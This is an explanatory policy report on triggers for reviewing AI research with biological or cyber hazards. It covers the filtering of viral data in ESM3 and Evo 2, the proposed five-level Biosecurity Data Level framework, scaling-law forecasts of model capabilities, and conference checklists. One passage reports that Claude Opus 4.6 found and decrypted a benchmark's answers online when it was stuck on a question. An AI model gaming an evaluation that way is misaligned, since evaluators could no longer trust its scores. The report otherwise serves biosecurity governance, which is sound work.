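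US agencies already run checks before researchers get access to data, to protect patients' privacy. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes two systems. At dbGaP, an NIH archive of human genetic data, a committee of federal employees reviews every request, including repeat requests from the same investigator. All of Us, a large NIH health study, vets each researcher rather than each request. Researchers take courses, pass an examination and publish a description of each study, and their institutions sign a contract. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed.

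The comparison with pathogens is limited because anyone can copy a dataset with almost no effort, while a laboratory has to grow, contain and ship a bacterium. A dataset is also dangerous only because of what people or models learn from it, whereas a pathogen can make someone ill by itself. A list of datasets therefore makes sense only if training data has a large effect on a model's harmful abilities.

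### What ESM3 and Evo 2 left out

The clearest measurements come from the protein model ESM3. Before EvolutionaryScale released the small open version, it removed training data that might help someone misuse the model. In the ESM3 supplement, Hayes and colleagues describe two lists of protein sequences to remove. The first contained about 4 million sequences that a public database labels as viral and that closely resemble almost nothing except other viral proteins. The second was based on an existing pathogen list, the US select agent list, and contained 147,000 non-viral and 40,000 viral sequences from the organisms on it.

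EvolutionaryScale then searched the training data for anything similar enough to either list and removed 10.6 million sequences. Its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* gives 2.78 billion natural proteins as the training set, so the filter removed only about 0.4% of the sequences.

To measure the filter's effect, the team trained a second model with the same compute and no filter. Both models predicted how single mutations would affect proteins, and the team compared the predictions with laboratory results from 217 datasets. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if a model puts the mutations in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. The team also tested how well the models predicted the shapes of viral proteins, scored on a separate scale from 0 to 1.

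| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, 28 viral datasets | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations, 189 other datasets | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Shapes of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The filtered model did about as well on viral mutations as a simple method that uses only the general rates at which one amino acid replaces another. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the model had learned essentially nothing about how those viral families evolve. Its predictions of viral protein shapes got only slightly worse, perhaps because much of what it learned about folding from other proteins also applies to viruses.

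This is good evidence that data shapes ability, because the two models differed only in the filter and the filter's effect was mostly confined to viruses. But the unfiltered model was already weak on viral mutations, and an older statistical method beat both models, so the filter made one model worse at the task without making the ability rare. The test also measured predictions about mutations in general, so it cannot show whether the filter reduced harmful uses more than beneficial ones.

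Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants) out of its training data. According to Nvidia, the first Evo model also excluded them. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and making predictions about them. According to ScienceBlog, it did no better than chance on some tasks involving eukaryotic viruses. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* says that it produced only random DNA when users asked for the missing viruses.

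Bloomfield and colleagues report that later training on the excluded data can restore some of the lost ability. This makes exclusion a weaker safeguard for a published model, but it is also a reason to ask what data the next project will use.

One developer's caution also does not bind others. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some make their best guess and voluntarily exclude viral data. By contrast, *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* (2026) introduces LucaVirus, a language model built specifically for viruses.

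### Five levels of pathogen data

In February 2026, Pannu and others proposed such guidance. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues for it. A workshop paper by Bloomfield and colleagues sets out the Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) framework. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data around the time of a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. They endorsed the general idea, but not necessarily every detail of the framework's five levels.

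| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Examples | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing covered by the higher levels | Most biological data | None; monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Viral genomes, protein sequences and protein structures | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross into people, survive outside a host or escape detection | Sequences with notes on function; measurements of binding to animal and human tissues | Checks on the user's identity; hardware keys; hidden marks that help trace leaks |
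| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Laboratory measurements of these properties; results from animal experiments | Approval of the proposed use; work inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of possible pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural strains | Data on variants with demonstrated increases in spread, virulence or immune evasion | Screening in advance; the strictest monitoring |

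The names imitate laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers do not correspond. A dataset's level depends on what a model could learn from it, and the higher levels mostly contain functional data, which are measurements that link a virus's sequence to what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues reason that cells and organisms are too complex to reliably predict properties such as virulence from a genome alone. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* also identifies a shortage of functional data as a current barrier to more capable models.

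At the two highest levels, researchers would run their code inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing system, instead of taking the data away. One model is OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers study English patient records this way. Training a large AI model would need much more computing power than such systems usually have, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for it.

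They say that the "vast majority" of biological data would stay at BDL-0. In *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Pannu, the host puts the restricted share at an estimated 1% and describes it as data that connects pathogen sequences to dangerous properties. That sounds like BDL-2 to BDL-4, which leaves out the plain viral sequences at BDL-1. The share removed from ESM3's training data suggests that including those sequences would not add much to the restricted share for proteins, though both numbers are rough.

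All four restricted levels concern viruses. Measurements of how anthrax bacteria cause disease or what makes botulinum toxin more potent would fall into BDL-0, although both agents were among the original 15 on the DURC list. The bacteriophage project that used Evo would also have faced no restriction, because its training genomes came from viruses that infect bacteria. Leaving out these genomes is reasonable for a framework aimed at pandemics, but a funder with wider concerns would have to add its own categories.

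### From controlling access to starting a review

The framework governs who may obtain data and under what conditions. It also includes something close to a research review for projects that produce data. The lead investigator would classify the data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of both scientists and their funders, would write the rules and handle the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to another independent body, and the rules would also apply to private laboratories.

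A team that *uses* the data would mainly encounter the framework when it asked for access. For the levels to trigger research review, a funder would have to add a duty for this team, such as stating on the application form which datasets the project will use for training or fine-tuning. A committee would then review any project that uses a dataset at or above a chosen level. Hanke and colleagues already include planned training on sensitive data among their conditions for reviewing a biological model. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, an interview with Pannu and Doni Bloomfield, discusses using NIH grant conditions to enforce data controls, and a grant condition could also require this disclosure.

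The trigger would have to cover existing data as well, because the proposed controls apply only to newly created data and a model trained next year will probably learn mostly from older data. A funder can include older data because it needs only a truthful answer from the applicant and doesn't have to control every copy.

A clerk would also need the names of specific datasets, because the levels describe kinds of data and their definitions rely on what someone could have "reasonably anticipated" a model would learn. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the DURC policies for asking scientists to apply the same phrase. They intend the Board to replace it with objective rules about viral families, types of data and quantities. A funder would need to go further and publish an index that assigns a level to each major dataset, including its later versions, so that the clerk could look it up.

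A project may also use a model trained on listed data without handling the data itself. A data trigger could cover some of these projects by treating any model trained on listed data as listed, but only if the developer has disclosed its training data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a separate proposal, by the biosecurity organisation NTI|bio, for tiered access to the tools themselves.

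### Objections to a list of data

Nobody can recall data that is already on the internet. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this, which is presumably why they concentrate on new data. Pannu argues on the podcast that even minor barriers would make a difference to lone actors and small groups, because anyone can currently download most of this data anonymously. As a reason to doubt how long such barriers will work, the host cites a report from Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6, stuck on a benchmark question, found the encrypted answers online and worked out how to decrypt them. For a review trigger, it matters less that data is public, because an applicant can declare a public dataset as easily as a private one. But the trigger doesn't cover someone who downloads the data and never applies for funding.

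A dataset's name is also easy to lose. Researchers merge datasets, rename files and pass on partial copies, often for ordinary reasons. The ESM3 filter compared the sequences themselves, so a new file name would have made no difference. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024), urged the US AI Safety Institute to develop tools that detect highly sensitive biological data in training sets. Such tools would probably work best on close copies. Palya and Nelson (2026), in *ADAPT*, point out that the field still has no workable definition of what makes a sequence a biosecurity concern, and that current screening tools cannot recognise a threat by its function. A table of transmission rates may contain no sequences, so it would need a different method.

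Someone could also generate equivalent data. The framework covers part of this, since BDL-1 includes computer-predicted protein structures as well as those measured in a laboratory. Functional measurements are harder to replace because they usually require experiments, which might themselves need review under the July 2026 policy. This protection may weaken as automated laboratories make the experiments easier to run.

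General language models are harder to cover because they learn biology from papers, textbooks and web pages, and no useful list could include all of these. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt whether excluding pathogen data would have much effect even on biological models, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. The ESM3 test is evidence against that doubt for one kind of prediction in one small model. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the framework would need revision if large models could generalise well enough from such data. For language models, review would have to rely mainly on some check other than a data trigger.

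Publishing a list also risks advertising which datasets are dangerous. The select agent list has been public for years, but its readers still have to obtain the organism, while readers of a data list may be able to download a listed dataset immediately. An authority could publish the general levels but keep the index private, letting institutions submit a dataset's name and receive its level. This would make misuse harder, but outsiders could no longer check the index for mistakes or entries that don't belong. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest planting decoy data that alerts the holder when someone opens it, though they warn that legitimate researchers must not use it by accident.

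Restrictions could do harm during an outbreak. The World Health Organization considers the sharing of pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. In January 2020 a researcher in China published the SARS-CoV-2 genome without asking the government's permission, and scientists designed vaccines from it very quickly. Pannu adds that this was possible partly because earlier work on the first SARS virus had shown the importance of its spike protein. Some of that work probably produced the kind of functional data that the higher levels would now restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but vaccine designers also need earlier research, so approved access would have to work well between outbreaks too.

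### How far this answers the National Academies

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set the lower compute threshold for biology, also asked the National Academies to study the security implications of pathogen datasets, as *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* recounts. The National Academies took a sceptical view of restricting data in their 2025 report. Their argument runs as follows:

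1. It is difficult to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to make a particular prediction.
2. Nobody can therefore pick out in advance the data points whose removal would stop a risky prediction, such as how to make a virus more virulent, and preserve a related beneficial one, such as whether a viral vaccine is harmless.
3. The main option left is to exclude "large swaths of data".
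4. The best models depend on using all the available data, so this approach would be impractical and more likely to hinder research.

The National Academies recommended that agencies pay for more high-quality public data and treat it as a strategic asset.

The narrower proposal addresses the worry about large swaths of data fairly well, because it leaves most data open. ESM3 lost almost none of its ability on non-viral proteins when its developers removed 0.4% of the sequences. But the proposal does not address the second step, separating risky predictions from beneficial ones. Removing the sequences made ESM3 worse at predicting viral mutations in general, which would hinder a vaccine designer as well as an attacker.

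Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlled access instead of deletion, so that approved scientists can still train on the restricted data. The National Academies had already noticed a drawback of this approach in All of Us, where researchers can build a model inside the secure workspace but cannot take it out, and doubted that the arrangement would suit the many types of biological data used for AI. The BDL framework's secure environment would likewise bar researchers from exporting models trained on high-hazard content. A university could then use the data to develop a vaccine model but could not publish the model for others to run.

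A review trigger avoids much of this dispute because it does not remove data from anyone's training set. If the authority lists a harmless dataset by mistake, the review wastes researchers' time but does not make any model less capable. The National Academies also recommended robust records of where data comes from, and an applicant would need those records to answer a funder's question.

Agreement on anything stricter may be slow. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design researchers, told the US government that it did not expect scientists to reach a consensus on the best way to reduce the risks, whether by restricting data, limiting access to models or adding institutional oversight.

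### Chemical data and software exploits

Chemistry looks like the easiest extension, because chemical datasets often record the hazard as a number. Campbell, Herington and White (2023), in *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk*, proposed treating an entry as sensitive if its measured property exceeds a chosen limit. They would then add random errors to the sensitive entries and share the whole dataset. Their aim was

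E[(prediction − true value)² | sensitive] ≫ E[(prediction − true value)² | not sensitive],

which means that a model trained on the shared data should make much larger errors on sensitive molecules than on the others.

The team tried this on a simple curve, on artificial data and on real measurements of lipophilicity, which is how strongly a molecule prefers an oily liquid to water. Distorting the molecules' structures raised the errors where the team wanted them, but distorting only the measured values was not enough. Leaving out the sensitive entries also generally worked well, though the team could not control the size of the effect. None of the three tests used toxicity data, so they show that the method can work, but not that it would stop anyone from designing a poison.

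The numerical limit is the useful part for a review trigger because a clerk could apply it without knowing any chemistry. Choosing what to list would be harder. A list limited to known chemical weapons might have missed the toxic-molecule project, whose researchers trained a model on drug-like molecules from a public database and steered it with a separate prediction of toxicity. Listing all toxicity data would have caught the project, but also much ordinary drug research, because companies use the same data to avoid harming patients. Campbell and colleagues themselves want toxicity data to remain generally available.

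Collections of software exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws in programs) fit the idea less well. Public collections have existed for many years and defenders use them to test their own systems, so listing them would repeat much of the trouble that the 2013 export controls caused. An exploit also becomes much less useful once the flaw is fixed, while a measurement of how a virus binds to human cells stays useful for much longer. The most sensitive collections would contain exploits for unrepaired flaws, and their contents could change every day.

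A better candidate would be a collection of tasks that automatically rewards a working attack, since it can also be used for training. Nobody appears to have proposed an equivalent of the five levels for such collections. Even a good set of levels would not cover the network-attack agents, because their developers did no training and so had no training data to declare.

### One proposal checked against the list

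A hypothetical team at a veterinary school wants to train a model on viruses from bats and pigs to predict which ones are likely to infect people, so that health agencies know which to watch. The funder has an index of datasets and reviews any project that trains on data at BDL-2 or above. The team lists four data sources in its proposal.

| Data | Holder | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Protein sequences from animals and bacteria | Public archive | BDL-0 |
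| Genomes of bat and pig viruses, without notes on function | Public archive | BDL-1 |
| Measurements of how strongly pig viruses bind to human and animal tissues | Another university | BDL-2 |
| Measurements of how well antibodies bind to coronavirus variants | A partner laboratory, which will collect them in the second year | BDL-3 or BDL-4 |

The clerk finds the first three datasets in the index within a few minutes, and the third is enough to start a review. The fourth does not exist yet, so it has no entry and the lead investigator has to classify it from a description. Its level is unclear because the framework places antibody binding at BDL-4 and, in effect, at BDL-3 too. The clerk does not have to choose between them, since both are above the funder's limit, but the partner laboratory will need to know the level before it decides how to store the results.

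The committee asks why a model meant to identify animal viruses that could infect people needs data on antibodies. The team says it hoped to add a second feature later, and agrees to drop the fourth source. The committee approves the third source on condition that the team tests the finished model before deciding whether to publish it.

Suppose the team had also dropped the third source and relied on the public genomes. The project would have fallen below the limit and gone ahead without a review. If accurate predictions depended on the binding measurements, the trigger would have worked as intended, because the team would have had a less capable model. If the genomes alone were enough, the model would be just as capable and no committee would have seen the proposal. The funder could lower its limit to BDL-1, but then nearly every project that trains a model on animal or plant viruses would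 need a review.

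## What can be checked before the paper is written

When the veterinary team applied for funding, it could name its datasets but not say how well its model would predict which viruses infect people, so the committee settled for a promise to test the finished model. Every candidate trigger has this problem to some degree, because some facts about a project are known before work starts and others only when the work is nearly done.

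### Six stages and the records they leave

A project that trains a model usually goes through six stages:

1. Idea or proposal: the team decides what to build and, if it needs a grant, writes this down.
2. Data acquisition: it downloads, buys or collects the training data.
3. Compute allocation: it reserves time on a university cluster or opens an account with a cloud company.
4. Training.
5. Evaluation: it tests what the model can do.
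6. Drafting: it writes the paper.

These stages can go by quickly. Fine-tuning a DNA model on bacteriophage genomes takes less than two days on one accelerator, so a student could think of the project on a Monday and have the model by Thursday. Many projects also have no proposal of their own. A five-year grant for research on DNA models may pay for twenty papers, most of which nobody had thought of when the funder approved it. An outsider's first chance to notice a trigger in those projects is when the team asks for data, computing time or access to a model.

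| Trigger | When the team first knows | Who else could verify it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field, such as biology or cyber | Idea | Anyone who reads the proposal | Proposal |
| Dataset used for training | Proposal, or data acquisition at the latest | The archive or laboratory that holds the data | Data-use agreement; download log |
| Training compute | Roughly at the proposal, more closely at compute allocation, exactly after training | The computing centre or cloud company | Cluster allocation; job log; cloud bill |
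| Existing model used, by name or risk tier | Proposal, or when the team gets access | The company that runs the model | Access approval; usage log; bill |
| Capability of concern that the team intends to create | Proposal | A specialist, by judgement only | Stated aims; planned tests |
| Capability of concern that the new model turns out to have | Evaluation | An independent tester with access to the model | Evaluation report |
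| Risk tier of the new model | After evaluation | An outside evaluator | Evaluation report; system card |

A cluster's job log is enough to set an upper limit on the compute a team used on that cluster. For example, eight accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, can perform at most about 4.8 × 10^21 operations in a week. However, the log cannot rule out that the team also used other machines.

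A data-use agreement names the dataset and the person who asked for it, but it exists only if somebody controls the data. If the team downloads files anonymously from a public archive, the funder has only the applicant's word. Similarly, a company can confirm which of its models a customer used and when, but nobody can confirm this for a model that the team has downloaded and runs on its own computer.

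### Inputs and effects

Datasets, compute budgets and existing models are inputs that a team must get before it can do the work, often from someone who keeps a record. The trained model's capabilities are an effect of that work, and there is no record of them until somebody tests the model. The pathogen policies likewise separated agents from outcomes.

Two rows of the table are harder to classify as inputs or effects. The risk tier of an existing model describes an effect, but it works as an input because somebody else measured it before the project began. An intended capability is an effect that the team can declare early. This helps if the team wants to predict drug resistance in viruses, but a team that wants to improve reasoning in general has no specific capability to declare.

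The division also depends on the assumption that nobody can forecast effects. If a team could predict a model's abilities from its planned size and data, reviewers could check effects at the proposal stage too. AI companies have tried hard to make such forecasts, because they want to know what a training run will produce before they pay for it.

### What scaling laws predict well

The most reliable forecasts are of a model's loss, or prediction error. A common formula is

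L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

where L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens, as in 6ND. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training would remove. Researchers find E and the other constants by training a series of smaller models, and then use the formula to predict the loss of a larger one.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that the relationship holds even for models with 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one chip. But small models are very sensitive to training settings, such as how much each step changes the parameters. The team needed to try 256 combinations of settings at each size to get an accurate law, and with only four combinations it found no law. Even with good tuning, small errors add up in extrapolations to much larger models.

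The loss by itself is of little use to a reviewer because it averages over all kinds of text, so a model could become much better at one harmful task while the average hardly moved. The reviewer needs a forecast for that task, and forecasts for individual tasks are much less reliable than forecasts of the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

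Small differences between experiments could also change the result. On one set of common-sense questions, scores improved steadily in one study but went up and down in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. The 39% comes from one collection of standard tasks, so it is not the probability that someone could forecast a particular harmful ability. Still, it shows that a reviewer can't assume a smooth trend without evidence for the task in question.

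### The best forecasts so far

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results. The team, at Apple, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Here Q is the share of questions a model answers correctly, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is its training compute. A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. If a model answers half the questions correctly and α is 0.2, ten times as much compute would reduce −log Q from 0.69 to 0.44, which raises accuracy to about 65%.

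The team fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. An older, more flexible formula had an average error of 2.5 points but was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so a forecaster would not have known in advance which formula to trust.

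Longer extrapolations have sometimes worked. Krajewski and colleagues mention that OpenAI used models trained with about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast its average result on a programming benchmark, although individual problems did not always follow the trend.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the formula with a small neural network that learned from the records of earlier training runs. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula, even though the team gave the formula the model's true future loss. The error ranged from 0.5 points on one well-known benchmark to 5.3 on another. On unfamiliar kinds of model, the standard formula's error was about four times as large as on familiar ones, while the network did much better. However, the network needs the model's scores from the first 20% of training,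 so it could support a check during training but not at the proposal stage.

General language models do not yet seem to be a good substitute. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked several of them to forecast how training runs would continue. It reports that, for individual runs, no forecaster did better across all the data sources than assuming the score would stay at its last value. Where scores had levelled off, the models predicted gains that did not occur.

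### Why these forecasts say little about hazards

An error of two points would be small enough for most reviews. If a funder wanted to examine any model likely to score above 50% on a test of harmful virology, a forecast of 70% would be enough to trigger a review. But the published results come from easier cases.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. If no small model has yet shown any sign of a harmful ability, reviewers have no usable scores to fit the formula to, and this is the case they should worry about most.

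The forecasts also depend on the training data staying the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have about the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. A project that adds restricted virus measurements to its training set does not meet that condition.

Cost is another obstacle. The Apple team ran 130 training experiments, and the largest run used for fitting would keep eight accelerators busy for about three weeks. A company planning a $70 million run will gladly pay for that, but a university group whose whole project takes a week will not. Many harmful abilities, such as designing viruses, also can't be scored against a set of known correct answers.

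The first problem has partial solutions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier method, PassUntil, which measures very small chances of success by letting a model attempt a task many times. A small model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would score zero on an ordinary test, but a forecaster could still extrapolate from its success rate. This could work for hacking tasks that software scores automatically, but it would be impractical for laboratory advice if an expert had to read all 10,000 answers. Heim and Koessler also caution that finding a gradual measure that predicts a sudden jump is itself difficult.

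Another possibility is to forecast a ceiling instead of a single score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses results from many models to estimate the upper range of what they can reach after further training. If researchers estimated ceilings for dangerous tasks, a reviewer could clear projects whose ceilings fall well below a dangerous level.

A company that trains a family of general models can therefore probably forecast some effects to within a few points. Research funders, however, will mostly deal with small groups that have a specialised model and unusual data, and these groups can forecast very little.

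### When an evaluation surprises its authors

If effects are hard to forecast, some projects will turn out to be hazardous only after they have started. The July 2026 policy already requires US biologists to stop and report unexpected dangerous gain-of-function research within 24 hours. If a funded project that has not been through national review turns out to have only the potential for a dangerous outcome, the investigator should halt it, analyse the risks and benefits with the institution's committee and inform the agency, but the policy sets no 24-hour deadline. Investigators can lose funding for failing to recognise or report unexpected dangerous research.

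An equivalent rule for machine learning might go like this:

1. Before training, the team writes down which harmful tasks it will test, when it will test them, and what result would count as a surprise. One possible limit is a score 10 points higher than the starting model's.
2. If a result passes the limit, the team stops any training or tuning that might raise it further. It does not publish the model, the code or the method.
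3. The team keeps the model but restricts access to a few named people. Deleting it would prevent anyone from checking the result.
4. Within a day, the team tells the person responsible for such reviews at its institution.
5. A committee decides whether the work can continue and what the team can publish.

If the pathologist's altered bacterium starts to kill resistant rice, she will probably notice even if she wasn't looking for it. But a harmful ability in a model can go unnoticed until somebody tests for it, so the rule has to require tests. If it only required teams to report surprises, it would reward those that ran no tests. A funder could check that the tests were run, because they leave dated files and usually a computing bill.

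A model can also cross the limit by luck. Suppose a test has 50 tasks and the starting model solves 20% of them. A new model with the same ability would score 32% or more about 3% of the time. If a team ran 20 independent tests like this, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 47%. After a first surprising result, a sensible team would pause, repeat the test on new tasks, and call the committee only if the result held up. The pause need not be long, since a training run can resume from a saved copy, while a halted animal experiment often has to start again.

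A project's risk can also rise unexpectedly because of changes outside it. The U.S. Government tells investigators with nationally reviewed projects to halt if the research "or context" changes in a way that increases the risk. Such changes would be common in machine learning, for instance whenever a company replaced the model behind a researcher's agent with a more capable one.

### What conferences ask, and when

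Machine learning already has a standard set of questions for authors, but authors answer them only at the end of a project. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, requires a checklist in each submitted paper and rejects papers that lack it without review. By the time authors submit, the model exists and the paper may already be online, since the conference's template has an option for preprints.

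Question 11 is the closest item to a hazard trigger. In the current wording, authors state whether the paper describes safeguards "for responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse". The examples are pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Authors can answer yes, no or, if the paper poses no such risks, not applicable. They judge the hazard themselves, and the question covers how they release the work, not whether anyone should have reviewed it first.

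The answers can be short. *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to assess whether research is reproducible, has one sentence saying that its method and dataset carry no risk of misuse. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), the entire justification is "none of that applies to our paper". Both answers are probably correct, but a careless team with a hazardous model could write the same. NeurIPS tells authors that answering "no" or "not applicable" is generally not grounds for rejection.

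Other questions on the checklist would be more useful to a clerk. NeurIPS asks for the compute behind each experiment and an estimate of the total, and asks whether failed or preliminary experiments used more. It also asks authors to cite the datasets and models they used, with the version. These are the inputs in the table, so a conference could apply compute, dataset and model triggers to the answers with little extra work.

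Under the guidelines, researchers don't have to discuss the potential harms of general methods. Someone who improves image generators might mention deepfakes, but someone who develops a generic method for optimising neural networks "do[es] not need to mention" that it could help others train deepfake models faster. This spares theorists some pointless speculation, but it also exempts methods like the one in *DeepSeekMath*.

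In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) goes further than the checklist. It refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it can investigate an accepted paper and revoke its publication status. It also points authors to a list of deprecated datasets, which they should not use except to audit or criticise them. Named lists of data are rare in machine learning research, but the datasets on this one are there because their creators withdrew them, not because anyone judged that a model could learn something dangerous from them.

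For its evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS (2026) now also requires a machine-readable file recording how a dataset was made, its limitations and its intended use. Software could search these files for listed sources. ACL Rolling Review, the shared review system for several language-processing conferences, has a similar checklist. Accepted papers now include the completed checklist as an appendix, according to its *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Researchers could use these appendices to estimate how many past papers a given input trigger would have flagged. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

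At submission, NeurIPS asks authors who studied human subjects whether they obtained approval from an ethics board, which they are supposed to do before the study begins. A conference could also ask whether a project met a hazard trigger and, if so, who reviewed it and when. Authors would then have a reason to arrange the review before they started.

### Three projects, stage by stage

A university team wants to predict which influenza variants resist antiviral drugs, so that hospitals can choose treatments. It plans a model with 300 million parameters and 10 billion training tokens, including a controlled set of laboratory measurements at BDL-3. Training takes 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or about half a day on one accelerator, so in the cluster's job log the run looks like an ordinary student project. But the team names the dataset in its proposal and states its aim openly, and the laboratory that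 holds the measurements can confirm the request before releasing them. Nobody can know at this stage whether the model will also learn something else, such as how to predict which variants spread more easily, so the committee asks for a test of that after training.

A public consortium, by contrast, wants to train a general language model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the EU threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, 4,000 accelerators would need about 86 days. The national computing centre has to approve the run months ahead, so reviewers hear of it early. A list of datasets is little help, because the consortium will train on much of the public web. The consortium has trained smaller models to plan the run and can forecast the loss and many ordinary benchmark scores fairly well, but it can't rule out a harmful ability that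 none of the smaller models showed. The committee therefore asks for tests on day 17, when the run is a fifth complete and most of the budget is unspent, and again at the end.

Two doctoral students want to build an agent that looks for weaknesses in simulated hospital networks. They will use a commercial model with restricted cyber features and will not train anything, so the rows for datasets and training compute are empty. The proposal names the model, and the company can confirm that they applied for access. Four months later the company releases a better model, and the students switch to it by changing one line of code. The proposal is now wrong about the only input anyone could check. The funder could find out about the change by asking to see the monthly bill. The students will know how much their own software adds only when they compare the agent with the model working alone. If they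 later move to an open-weight model on their own server, there will be no bill to check, and the funder will have to rely on their notes.

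## Combining triggers and keeping them current

No single trigger would have covered all three projects, because each was identifiable by a different fact. The obvious response is to use several triggers at once, as the US government did in 2024 when it required both a listed agent and a listed outcome to trigger review.

### Three ways to combine conditions

Existing rules combine conditions in three ways:

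- Both conditions required. Most duties under California's SB 53 apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. The 10^23 threshold for biological models also had two parts, the amount of compute and the kind of data.
- Either condition sufficient. In the EU, a model can count as posing systemic risk because of its training compute or because the Commission designates it.
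- A cheap condition followed by a judgement. Under the 2014 US policy, a listed agent sent a project to a committee, which then decided whether the work was DURC. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends the same order for AI models, with compute as the filter and capability tests for the models that exceed the threshold.

The second condition can serve to protect smaller developers rather than to identify hazards. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost over $100 million. The cost condition would have continued to protect smaller developers as compute got cheaper.

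To see what each combination does, take the earlier example of 10,000 papers, 10 of them hazardous. Suppose that triggers A and B each catch 80% of the hazardous papers and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, the share of hazardous papers caught is

both required: s_A × s_B = 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

either sufficient: 1 − (1 − s_A)(1 − s_B) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%.

The same formulas give 0.25% and 9.75% for the share of harmless papers flagged. For the third method, suppose a trained reader recognises 90% of the hazardous papers and wrongly sends on 5% of the harmless ones.

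| Rule | Hazardous papers caught, of 10 | Harmless papers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | 8.0 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Both required | 6.4 | 25 | 20% |
| Either sufficient | 9.6 | 974 | 1.0% |
| A, then a reader | 7.2 | 25 | 22% |
| Either, then a reader | 8.6 | 49 | 15% |

Flagging papers that meet either trigger and then having a person read them catches more hazardous papers than either trigger alone, with far better precision. Someone has to read 984 papers, which takes 164 hours at ten minutes each.

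The errors of real triggers are rarely independent. A trigger for viral data and a trigger for virology terms would both flag many of the same vaccine papers. If B also flags half of the harmless papers that A flags, requiring both achieves very little, because the combination flags 250 harmless papers instead of 25 and precision falls from 20% to 2.5%.

Overlap among the hazardous papers, by contrast, favors requiring both conditions. If A and B catch the same eight, requiring both still catches all eight. But if A catches only the five biology papers and B only the five cyber papers, requiring both catches none of the ten, while accepting either catches them all. A funder should therefore require both conditions only if they tend to flag the same hazardous papers but different harmless ones.

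### Three rules written out

Here are three rules that a funder could adopt:

1. Dataset rule: a project goes to a committee if the team will train or fine-tune a model on data at BDL-1 or above *and* the proposal names a capability of concern as something the team intends to create or test.
2. Model rule: a project goes to a committee if it uses a model whose developer rates it High or above in an area such as biology or cyber *and* the project itself is in that area.
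3. Reader rule: a project goes to a trained reader if it uses data at BDL-1 or above for training, meets the model rule, *or* names a capability of concern. The reader sends it to a committee if the results could make someone measurably better at a named harmful task than published tools already do.

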